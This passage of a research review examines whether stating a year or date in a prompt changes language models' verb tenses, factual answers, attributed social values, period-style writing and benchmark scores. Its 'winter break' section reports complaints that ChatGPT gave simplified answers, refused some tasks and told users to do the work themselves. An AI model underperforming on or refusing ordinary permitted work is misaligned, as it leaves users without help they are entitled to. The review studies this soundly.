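| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
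| Qwen3.5, 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The team takes this to mean that prompting generally fails to move the tense year. That fits Qwen3.5-4B and 9B perfectly, but it is too strong for the table as a whole. In Qwen3.5-27B the tense year matched the prompt more than half the time, and in Gemma 3 4B it matched more often than the stated year did. Requiring an exact match is also strict, since a tense year of 1871 for a target of 1870 counts as a failure. The match rates don't rise steadily with model size, so they are hard to extrapolate to the leading commercial assistants, which presumably have far more than 27 billion parameters.

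Training the smaller OLMo2 model on shifted years worked better than prompting for some future targets, but not for past ones. The next table compares both methods with a third, editing the model's weights to change its associations between years and verbs. The edits used phrases such as "In 1995 he" so that the model didn't simply learn the test prompt.

| Target year | Tense year after a system prompt | Tense year after training on shifted years | Tense year after editing year–verb associations |
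|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

After the model was trained on shifted years, it stated the target year, but its tense year was 2020 for all four past targets. For 2041 and 2058, the tense year moved most of the way to the target. A likely reason is that pretraining text contains many sentences that put 1995 or 2010 in the past, and fine-tuning would have to overcome them to move the present back to 1988. Far fewer sentences mention 2041. If this is right, a model has more difficulty adopting a historical date as its present than a date slightly in the future.

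The tense year and the stated year can each change without the other. Editing the associations brought the tense year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the fact that completes "The current year is" moved the stated year exactly to every target and left the tense year between 2020 and 2023.

### The year of a model's facts

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose correct answers had changed over time, each with at least five different ones since 2000, and asked models to answer them without mentioning a date. The answers from LLaMa2, an open model with a cutoff of September 2022, fitted 2019 best. It often gave outdated answers even though its training data included newer ones.

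Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the largest LLaMa2 model, with 70 billion parameters, answer questions as of 2022. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer for that year. The unmodified model scored 17.2. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five examples, raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with answers from 2022 raised it to 27.9, even though neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a date. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model had probably learned to prefer newer answers it already knew. Fine-tuning also worked for earlier years. A model trained to give answers from 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the unmodified model. The easiest year to train the model towards was 2019.

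Stating a year therefore changed models' factual answers more readily than it changed their verb tenses in the Stanford experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Zhao and colleagues put the year right next to the question and added examples, which is a much stronger cue than a date at the top of a conversation.

The Stanford team also tested whether a model's factual answers show which year it treats as the present. They asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. OLMo2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the models gave the current answer 25% of the time but refused to answer more than half the questions. In another test, the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Summer Olympics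 in Los Angeles, there", a model with a 2023 cutoff should prefer a future verb, because those games take place in 2028. The models preferred the past tense for this and every other event. The wording may partly explain this, since "During the..., there" often begins an account of something that is over. Even so, an event in a prompt may be a much weaker cue to the date than a stated year.

A model's "current year" depends heavily on how one measures it, and a fourth measure gives different years again. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the similarity of pairs of years, covering every year from 1525 to 2524. People tend to distinguish things near them more finely than things far away, so Li and colleagues took the stretch of years that each model distinguished most sharply as its present. Five models had a fairly clear one: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011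 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 and 2020 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 2024 for GPT-4o. The Stanford team, by contrast, found a tense year of 2022 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues warn that other factors influence their estimates, and they assumed a present of 2025 for the rest of their analysis.

### What this could mean for values

The Stanford team did not measure values, so applying their results to values is an inference. A model learns from a huge number of sentences that 1960 goes with "were". It may learn norms in a similar way, from the many sentences whose writers assume that children should obey or that women should vote. If so, a date line could leave those norms unchanged. An assistant whose system prompt gives the year as 1870 might state that it is 1870 and still judge the caning of a child as it would without the date. In the worked example, the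 line would change the stated year but barely raise *w*, the weight on old text.

The analogy may not hold. The link between years and tenses is among the most common patterns in English, and a rarer association might be easier to override. Norms might also behave more like facts, which followed a stated year in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. And in some models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, a prompt can shift even the tense year fairly often.

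If the inference is right, it affects how to interpret a test that finds no effect. Suppose a tester adds "The current year is 1870" and a model's moral judgments don't change. The model may have the same norms for every period, or the line may have been too weak a cue to bring out the norms of 1870. Checking the tense year under the same prompt would help distinguish these. If the model still writes "In 1950 there were", the added date hasn't changed even its use of tense, so the test is weak evidence about whether its norms depend on the period, and real text from 1870 would be a better cue.

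The OLMo2 results also suggest that further pretraining on newer text can move associations that a prompt leaves alone.

### How models represent other periods

To adopt the norms of 1870, a model would also need some representation of periods other than the present. There is good evidence that models put years in order internally, and a mathematical explanation of why. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from how often two years occur close together in text. They found that this follows a simple pattern:

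P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × P(*j*) × C(|*i* − *j*|)

Here P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the frequencies of the two years, P(*i*, *j*) is how often they occur together, and C depends only on the number of years between them, getting smaller as the gap grows. So 1914 and 1918 occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and roughly the same is true of any other two years that are four years apart.

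Karkada and colleagues then considered word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a list of numbers based only on which words it occurs with. They proved that, under this pattern, the numbers for successive years must follow waves. The slowest wave runs roughly from one end of the timeline to the other, which puts the years in order. The next bends this line into a curve, and faster ones add ripples. The same shapes appear inside large language models.

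The order doesn't depend only on sentences that name two dates. The months of the year form a ring instead of a line, and the ring survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the data on how often one month occurs with another. Words such as "ski" still linked December and January because they occur with both. The Stanford team cites this result to explain why the tense year resists change. This support is indirect because Karkada and colleagues altered the training statistics, not the prompt. But the result suggests that information about time is spread over a large vocabulary, which would help explain why a passage of old text is a stronger cue than a date.

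Other researchers have looked for the individual components that respond to dates, though this work does not examine values. Li and colleagues found that roughly 1% of the neurons in the models they examined respond much more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports that some internal features respond to dates in general and others to particular years, and that changing them can help or disrupt the recall of dated facts.

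### The Time Travel Engine

"Time Travel Engine" (An and colleagues, January 2026) is the main attempt to move a model along its internal timeline, and it also makes a claim about morals. The method adds a direction for a historical period to the model's activations while the model generates text.

To find a direction, An and colleagues first gave the model an "Era Charter", a system prompt that tells it to take on the persona of a given period. In that persona it completed 15 tasks, such as describing a spring morning or explaining how to treat a fever. It then did the same tasks in a modern persona. The direction for the period is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. In a refined version, An and colleagues mixed this with a direction from real texts of the period, and fitted a smooth curve through the periods so that they could also aim at dates in between. They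 then changed the activations *h* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + λ × |*h*| × *v*

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and |*h*| is the size of the original activations. The strength λ was between 0.05 and 0.15, so the added vector was 5% to 15% as large as the original activations.

An and colleagues tested whether such a direction represents more than style. They collected sentences with the same meaning in the language of different periods, such as "Time waits for no one" and "Tyme abideth noon, it passeth as a streem". They estimated the main directions of style from the differences between the sentences' activations, then removed the components along those directions from the period direction and used the remainder.

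Two tests support the method. An and colleagues tested the directions on real texts they had not used to build them, and each period's direction made the model comparatively good at predicting texts from that period. The directions therefore distinguish one past period from another, at least in language. They also asked for things like famous philosophers, major inventions or ways to light a room, and checked whether the answers existed at the time. With the refined method, 26% of the things Qwen2.5-14B named dated from after the period.

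Removing style had mixed effects. On a set of questions about modern topics, the share of names that were too late fell from 19% to 17% in Qwen2.5-14B but rose from 28% to 36% in Gemma 2 9B. Results varied widely between samples, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points, so the smaller change means little. Removing style also made the model noticeably worse at keeping to the oldest period. An and colleagues accept that they could not fully separate style from content.

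An and colleagues have much weaker evidence for their claim that the change goes beyond vocabulary to a "deeper shift toward the moral and cosmological worldviews" of the period. They rely on a handful of sample answers to the question "How should one live a good life?" With the model's activations unchanged, the answer began by noting that philosophers have asked this for thousands of years. When the model was pushed towards 1500 to 1700, its answer advised the reader to know himself and then seek virtue. When it was pushed towards ancient China, its answer listed filial piety and reverence as the two most important things and quoted the *Book of Rites*. These answers fit their periods, but An and colleagues measured only vocabulary, inventions and names, and didn't score moral content systematically.

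The way the directions were built is also a problem. In one of the 15 tasks, the model had to describe a person of great virtue, and in another it had to explain why certain behaviour is improper or illegal. It answered both in the persona of the period, so the direction includes some of what the model believes about that period's morals. Adding the direction may therefore simply make the model role-play again without the instruction, rather than change the values it expresses as itself.

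Researchers can also easily misjudge what a direction controls. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one direction for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each direction by comparing activations under an instruction to apply the theory with activations under a neutral instruction. In all three models tested, prompting for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's. But the direction for either theory changed both scores in the same way, and the two directions often produced word-for-word identical answers. The directions mostly represented a general request to apply some ethical theory. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did have separate effects.

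An and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing with a modern persona, which should cancel out the general effect of playing a character but not the effect of whatever all past periods have in common. A direction labelled "1500 to 1700" might produce spelling and grammar specific to that period, but on moral questions it might only make the model more solemn and pious. One could test this by taking a moral question on which two past periods disagreed and checking whether each period's direction moves the model towards that period's own answer.

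Even a positive result wouldn't distinguish between the dates that matter most for current assistants, because An and colleagues divide the history of English into four periods and the last runs from 1700 to the present. Parents in 1870 and parents in 2020 both belong to that period, so the experiments can't show whether a model has separate directions for their views on caning.

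## Does naming a year change the values a model attributes to people?

The simplest way to test whether a model separates the norms of different periods is to ask it what people believed in each one. This tests only the values the model attributes to people, but it shows whether the model has learned which norms go with which period, knowledge it would need to switch between them. Researchers can check the answers for the last few decades against opinion surveys.

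### Countries on a map of values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, the largest and longest-running study of values across countries. Each round of the survey, called a wave, puts many of the same questions to new samples of people. Researchers often summarise the answers on a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn at home. A country where many people want children to learn obedience scores as more traditional. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and covers trust, happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether people put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government.

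A country's position on an axis is an average over that axis's *n* questions:

position = (1/*n*) × Σ ± (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the country's average answer to a question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all respondents' answers. The sign ensures that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, respondents rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with a standard deviation of 2.81. If a country's average rose from 3 to 5, that question's term would rise by 2/2.81, or 0.71. Eight items count equally on the first axis, so the country would move 0.09 units along it. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

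Daryani and colleagues used the 40 countries that the survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, including in the latest wave. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each prompt gave a survey question and asked what proportion of a population would choose each answer. The first version described the population only as "adults", the second named a country, and the third named a country and a year, as in "adults living in Argentina in 2017". They averaged ten replies to each prompt and placed the results on the map with the same formula.

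### The default year

Naming the country brought the models' answers much closer to that country's latest surveyed position. The average distance fell from between 0.49 and 0.62 units to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen). The models did best on Iran and worst on Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, so the amount of text available in a country's language can't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

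Daryani and colleagues compared each undated answer with the country's position in every survey wave and took the nearest wave as the period it fitted. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed. On average, the nearest wave came 4.5 years before the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude. The latest surveys mostly date from 2017 to 2020, so the values these models attribute to people when no year is named may be more than a decade old.

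These figures probably exaggerate the delay. The survey has no waves after the latest one, so an error can only move the nearest match to an earlier wave. A model with purely random errors would therefore seem to lag. On the axis from survival to self-expression, the errors don't look like delay. Most of the countries have moved towards self-expression, so an outdated picture should place them too close to survival, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed them too close to self-expression. On the other axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 leaned slightly towards tradition, as an outdated picture would.

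*ChronoCulture* gives similarly mixed evidence from a larger set of questions. It combines the World Values Survey with another international programme and covers 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. When no year was given, the predictions of its six models fitted the latest survey best in 46 to 48% of cases and an earlier one in the rest. This is weak evidence that the models favour the past, because if a question has three survey years, the latest would fit best only a third of the time by chance.

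### What a different year changes

In the study by Daryani and colleagues, adding the latest survey year to the prompt barely affected accuracy, though it should have corrected any delay. GPT-5.5's answers moved 0.009 units closer to the surveyed position, Claude's moved 0.005 units away, and the changes for the other two models fell in between. This result alone is weak evidence, because "adults living in Germany" and "adults living in Germany in 2018" describe nearly the same people.

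*ChronoCulture* tested six models on 10,360 pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as France in 2010 and France in 2020. Compared with an undated prompt, naming the year made 20 to 44% of the predictions about people's values more accurate and a similar share less accurate. But where opinion had changed most, naming the older year improved the average prediction in all six models. Naming the newer year helped little, presumably because the models already assumed a recent date.

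So naming a year can change the values a model attributes to people, at least when the real difference is large. Daryani and colleagues found the same when they compared the models' answers for a country's first and last survey years. For 83 to 92% of the countries, the model's movement on the map was less than 90 degrees from the real one, so the two went in broadly the same direction. For half to two-thirds of the countries, the difference was within 45 degrees. But nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that moved all of them that way would score well even without any information about particular countries.

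The models also underestimated how much most countries had changed. In the ten countries that had changed steadily in one direction, such as Canada, Romania and Brazil, the models' median predicted change ranged from 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the real change. In the four countries that had hardly changed, all the models predicted too much change. Both errors would appear if a model assumed roughly the same amount of change everywhere.

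*ChronoCulture* shows this compression in individual questions. In Canada, attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted similar answers for both years. Among the pairs where opinion had shifted, the models gave identical predictions for both years in 10 to 56% of cases, depending on the model and the size of the shift. Even when the predictions differed, both were usually closer to the same one of the two surveys, and each fitted its own year best in only 9 to 15% of the pairs. When the real shift was larger, the models got its direction right more often but predicted a smaller share of it.

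Accuracy also depended on the topic. For large shifts in views on family and priorities in life, the models predicted the right direction in 82 to 94% of cases, but for democracy and social inequality they did so in only about 50%, no better than guessing. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of respondents who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, which a general story about modernisation would not predict. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that the models have learned such a story, in which societies become more secular and tolerant over time, and use the year to estimate roughly how far along a country is.

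Another possible explanation for the compression is that a model has learned more about a period than it can express as percentages in answer to a survey question. Daryani and colleagues note that their results don't rule this out. A short phrase with a year in it may be a poor way to retrieve what the model has learned.

### Do the models know when values changed?

If the models had learned only the general trend, they would reproduce the direction of a country's change but not its timing. Daryani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the models' steps.

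For example, the survey covered India in 2001, 2006, 2012 and 2023, so its path on the map has three steps. For each step, Daryani and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between India's real movement and the model's. The cosine is 1 if both go in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average of the three cosines measures how well the model's path matches India's. They also calculated this average for all six possible orders of the model's steps, so the model's movement for 2001 to 2006 might be compared with India's from 2012 to 2023. The timing score is the average cosine in the right order minus the average over all six orders.

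India's values almost reversed direction in 2012, turning 169 degrees. For simplicity, suppose India moved forwards in the first two steps and exactly backwards in the third. A model that always moves India forwards gets cosines of 1, 1 and −1, an average of 0.33. Its three steps are identical, so reordering them changes nothing and its timing score is zero. A model that moves India forwards twice and then backwards gets an average of 1 in the right order. In two of the six possible orders the backward step is last and the average is 1, but in the other four the average is −0.33. The mean over all six is 0.11, so this model's timing score is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

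Where India's real path turned, GPT-5.5's path for India changed direction by only 15 degrees, so it continued almost straight. Qwen's path turned by 43 degrees and Gemini's by 67. Claude's turned by 162 degrees, nearly as sharply as the real one, but the two steps around its turn were together only 48% as long as the real steps.

Across the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, most of the agreement remained after shuffling. Gemini's average cosine was 0.40 in the right order and 0.28 when shuffled, so about 70% of its agreement with the surveys did not depend on timing. For Qwen, the figure was 99%. Only Gemini and Claude had timing scores significantly above zero, and Claude's was borderline. Most of the countries have just two steps, which makes the test weak. The results were somewhat better in the 14 countries with three steps, where GPT-5.5 also did significantly better in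 the right order and Gemini's timing score rose to 0.20. When Daryani and colleagues instead excluded nine countries that were missing some survey questions, only Gemini's score remained significant.

Reversals are a harder test, because a model that follows the general trend will get them wrong. Six countries had clearly reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees in the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The four models met both conditions in 4 of 24 cases. They turned sharply enough in seven, but that isn't good evidence that they knew about the reversals, because a third of random turns, or eight out of 24, would be expected to be that sharp.

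The table summarises the results for each model. The two columns of cosines cover all 36 countries.

| Model | Lag of undated answers | Share of real change, steadily moving countries | Average cosine, right order | Average cosine, shuffled | Reversals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 68% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
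| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 58% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 45% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1 of 6 |

For countries whose values changed steadily, naming a year shifted Qwen's answers more than those of the other models, but the shifts showed no sign of matching when those values changed. A model that responds more strongly to a year therefore isn't necessarily more accurate about it.

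### A survey without moral questions

Models may also understate change over time in other subjects. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models simulate a yearly survey of people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The real survey ran every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020, and asked about topics such as tools, staffing and automation. For each year, the models predicted what percentage of respondents would choose each answer.

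When Giarimpampa and colleagues repeated a prompt, each model gave similar percentages, but these matched the real surveys poorly in every year. The match was no better for years before a model's knowledge cutoff than for years after it. If the models had memorised the published reports, they should have matched the earlier surveys better. The models seem to have described a generic security team regardless of the year.

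This is weaker evidence than the studies of values provide. Giarimpampa and colleagues mainly measured how well each year's answers matched that year's survey, and a model could keep a constant score while its answers changed in the wrong way. Most of the models were also old or small, including GPT-3.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the results make it less likely that compression comes from something specific to moral questions, such as post-training that makes a model attribute unpopular views to people less often.

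### Writing as someone from the period

The surveys in these studies go back only to 1985, so researchers can't use them to check a model's account of the norms of 1870. Instead, they have compared models' writing with texts written at the time.

Prompting worked poorly in an early attempt to make a model write in a period style. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date texts, most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period closely but was less coherent. GPT-4o-mini also matched the period closely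 after fine-tuning on about two thousand passages from it.

Style is easier to imitate than attitudes, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. The subjects included facts, such as the cause of beri-beri, and attitudes, such as the racial generalisations common in descriptions of distant places. Experts judged 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914, and 80% of those from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They found this difficult, partly because they had to decide, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" In a second test, experts saw a real passage next to three models' answers and had to pick the real one. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

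The 866 questions in *Chronologic* draw on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, and nearly all the correct answers come from those texts. Each question comes with a description of the context, because people of the same period disagreed. For one question, the model has to answer as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would, explaining how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer gives the credit to Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which gave the credit to Macaulay.

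In one form of the test, the model writes its own answer, and another model compares it with the real text and several weaker alternatives. The next table shows some of the results. The writing score covers tasks such as composing a passage or a line of dialogue that suits the context. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that real period texts average 90. The last column shows how much later than the requested date the model's style appeared to be.

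| Model | Writing score | Knowledge and inference score | Apparent date of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years too late |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 years too late |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 years too late |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 years too late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years too late |

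Underwood and colleagues checked the writing scores against human preferences and found that people preferred the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time when the gap was 10 points. On that basis, people would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to GPT-4o's roughly 73% of the time. The best prompted models are now far ahead of talkie, the vintage model, but still fall short of real period writing.

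The descriptions of the context affected the answers. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the descriptions from other questions, its writing score fell from 68 to 54. A description includes the writer's nationality, occupation or genre as well as the date, so the drop doesn't show how much of the effect came from the year alone.

In the other form of the test, Underwood and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to the real text and to several wrong alternatives, instead of having it write. They counted how often the real text was the most probable. Talkie did best here, with its base model ranking the real text first in 40% of the questions with a missing phrase or sentence and 25% of the writing tasks. Talkie's modern twin, trained on web pages, did so in 18% and 14%, and Qwen2.5-72B in 11% and 9%. Modern models can do worse than guessing on these questions because some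 of the wrong alternatives are in modern prose, to which they assign a higher probability.

This may be the same split that appeared with the current year, where a stated date often changed the year a model gave but not the verb tense it predicted. A strong modern model can work out what a writer of 1880 might say and then write it, while weaker modern models still assign higher probability to modern phrasing even when the prompt describes an older writer. But the comparison is uneven, because Underwood and colleagues could only measure these probabilities in open models. Qwen2.5-72B also wrote poor answers, with a writing score of 20, so it isn't clear that the leading models have the same weakness.

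The leading models still made errors that bear directly on values. When Underwood and colleagues read the answers, they found that models tended to caricature how the period's norms differed from today's. Women in the stories could become exaggeratedly pious, and characters said "thee" and "thou" where real people of the period wouldn't have. This is the opposite of the compression in the surveys, so a model may understate how much opinion changed between 1999 and 2022 but exaggerate how much Victorians differed from people today. Both errors fit a coarse picture of the past that contains a few famous contrasts and little between them, though the evidence of caricature comes from reading the answers, not from a score.

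Models can often recognise such faults when shown the alternatives. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored badly and asked the model that wrote them to choose between its own answer and the real text. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the real text 71 to 84% of the time. These models therefore had access to at least some of the knowledge missing from their writing.

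### Leaving out what came later

To describe the norms of an earlier year, a model must also ignore what it knows about later ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether models can do this by telling them to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. Some questions were directly about something that had changed, such as who was president. Others were about the meaning of a word. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The hardest questions were about indirect consequences of later events. A model whose knowledge supposedly ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

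The three models in the main test succeeded on about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70% of those on word meanings, but only 19.2% of those on indirect consequences. They could leave out a later fact when asked about it directly, but often failed to leave out its effects on other things. Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

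A better prompt also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a version of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered it to 25%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time, and the better prompt worked 90% of the time.

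Norms probably resemble the indirect questions more than the direct ones. A model told that its knowledge ends in 1960 might correctly leave out every later law against caning but still describe caning as people came to see it after those laws. Checking individual facts would not reveal this mistake. None of these tests included moral attitudes, though, so it is unclear whether the improvement in reasoning models carries over to them.

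### From other people's values to the model's own

All of these tests tell the model whose views or knowledge to represent. GPT-6 Astra's skill at period writing and every result on the map of values are therefore compatible with moral views that never change. The prompts for the map asked about adults in a certain country, not about the model's own opinion. Even the version that named no country asked the model to describe a population.

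The survey questions could be adapted to test the values a model expresses as its own. A tester could ask a model to rate how justifiable abortion is, on the same scale from 1 to 10, with a date appearing only in the background. The tester could then compare how much the model's own rating changes between two dates with how much its estimate of public opinion changes. If the estimate changes a lot but the rating stays the same, the model's knowledge of the period is separate from its values. If the rating moves in the same direction as the estimate, an era effect is a serious possibility, and the tester would need to check that the model hadn't misread the question as being about public opinion.

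The results of such a test would depend on the dates chosen. If a model's own values drew on the same coarse picture of the past, moving the date from 1999 to 2023 might change its rating too little to distinguish from noise. Moving it to 1870 should have a larger effect, but the model might then express harsher or more pious opinions than most people held at the time.

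## Does today's date in the prompt change how an assistant behaves?

The date in an assistant's system prompt isn't an instruction to express someone else's views, as the prompts for surveys and period writing are. It shouldn't affect how the assistant does a coding task or answers an algebra question. The first widely discussed claim that it does affect behaviour was about the assistant's effort rather than its values.

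### The winter break

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that the model had become lazy, giving simplified answers, refusing some tasks and telling people to do the work themselves. OpenAI said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and hadn't intended any change, CIO Dive reported. Some users proposed a "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December and was doing less itself because the system prompt included the date. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* credits Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, with advancing this idea.

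If the hypothesis were true, this would be a date effect that nobody put there on purpose. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May. But he thought the effect was small enough to be chance.

The evidence came from Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task under two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December, and collected 477 completions for each. According to Lynch's post, which Willison (2023) reproduced, the completions averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. Lynch's t-test found that if the month made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in four million.

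Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of the completions don't follow a normal distribution, which the t-test assumes. Arawjo found no significant difference using a test suited to such data, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* However, TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had reproduced Lynch's result.

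The objection about normality is fairly weak, because a t-test mainly needs the averages to be approximately normally distributed, and averages of 477 completions usually are, unless a few completions are extremely long. Lynch's figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. A replication would need about 140 completions for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, so a smaller replication that found no gap would be weak evidence against it.

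The design is a bigger problem than the choice of test. Lynch's 954 completions are good evidence about one coding task under two specific system prompts, but they can't show that December is special. If every month's name changed the length by an arbitrary amount, December would still produce shorter answers than May half the time. A sound test would use many tasks, several wordings and all twelve months. The winter break hypothesis predicts that December falls below nearly all the other months, and perhaps that August does too. The gap between March and April, when people work about equally hard, would show how much of the variation is unrelated to holidays.

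### Every date of one year

*Dating the Model*, published in September 2026, comes closer to this design. The study gave nine open models the same tests under every date of 2024, changing nothing else in the prompt. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the nine, checked the questions and found none whose answer depended on the date. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between a model's scores on its best and worst dates.

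| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three datasets) | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| School mathematics problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Writing Python functions | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The date in the prompt even changed how the models ranked. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-Next had the best score when the prompt gave the date as 26 June, but GPT-OSS 120B overtook it when the date was 27 June.

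However, the best and worst of more than 360 dates are bound to be much further apart than two typical dates. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores on its best and worst dates differed by 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. The largest multiple-choice gap was GPT-OSS 120B's 6.1 points, which is 12 of the 198 questions on a difficult science test.

Other small changes in the study had similar effects. When the date varied, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score was 0.78% of its average. It was also 0.78% across six wordings of the system prompt, 0.75% across different orders of the answer options, and 0.61% across batch sizes (how many questions the computer processes together). Changing the user's location in the system prompt had about as large an effect as changing the date. These results suggest that the model is sensitive to almost any edit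 to its system prompt.

An era effect should also produce a pattern across dates, and the study looked for three kinds in the multiple-choice results. It first checked whether scores rose or fell over the year. The median correlation between date and score was 0.02 across 27 combinations of model and dataset. It then checked whether a date that raised a model's score on one dataset also raised it on another, and whether the same dates raised different models' scores. In both cases, a date moved the two scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

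The study concludes that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset. That is fair overall, but the correlations for individual combinations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With so many dates, a correlation of 0.53 would almost never occur by chance if the dates were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their tokens, so they aren't quite independent, but a few models may well have had a real trend over the year on a particular test. Some of these trends went up and others went down, so a shared association with seasons or workload can't explain them.

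The date had more influence when a model wrote out its working or was less sure of its answer. The study read multiple-choice answers from a single token, but on mathematics problems the model writes out a solution, and a different word near the start can lead to a different solution. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering the MMLU questions, its score became more sensitive to the date. The model gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to those that changed.

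In tests of values, if an assistant is almost evenly divided on a moral question, nearly any edit to the prompt could switch its answer. A short verdict may also be less sensitive to the date than a long piece of writing, such as a school discipline policy.

### How answers change while the score stays still

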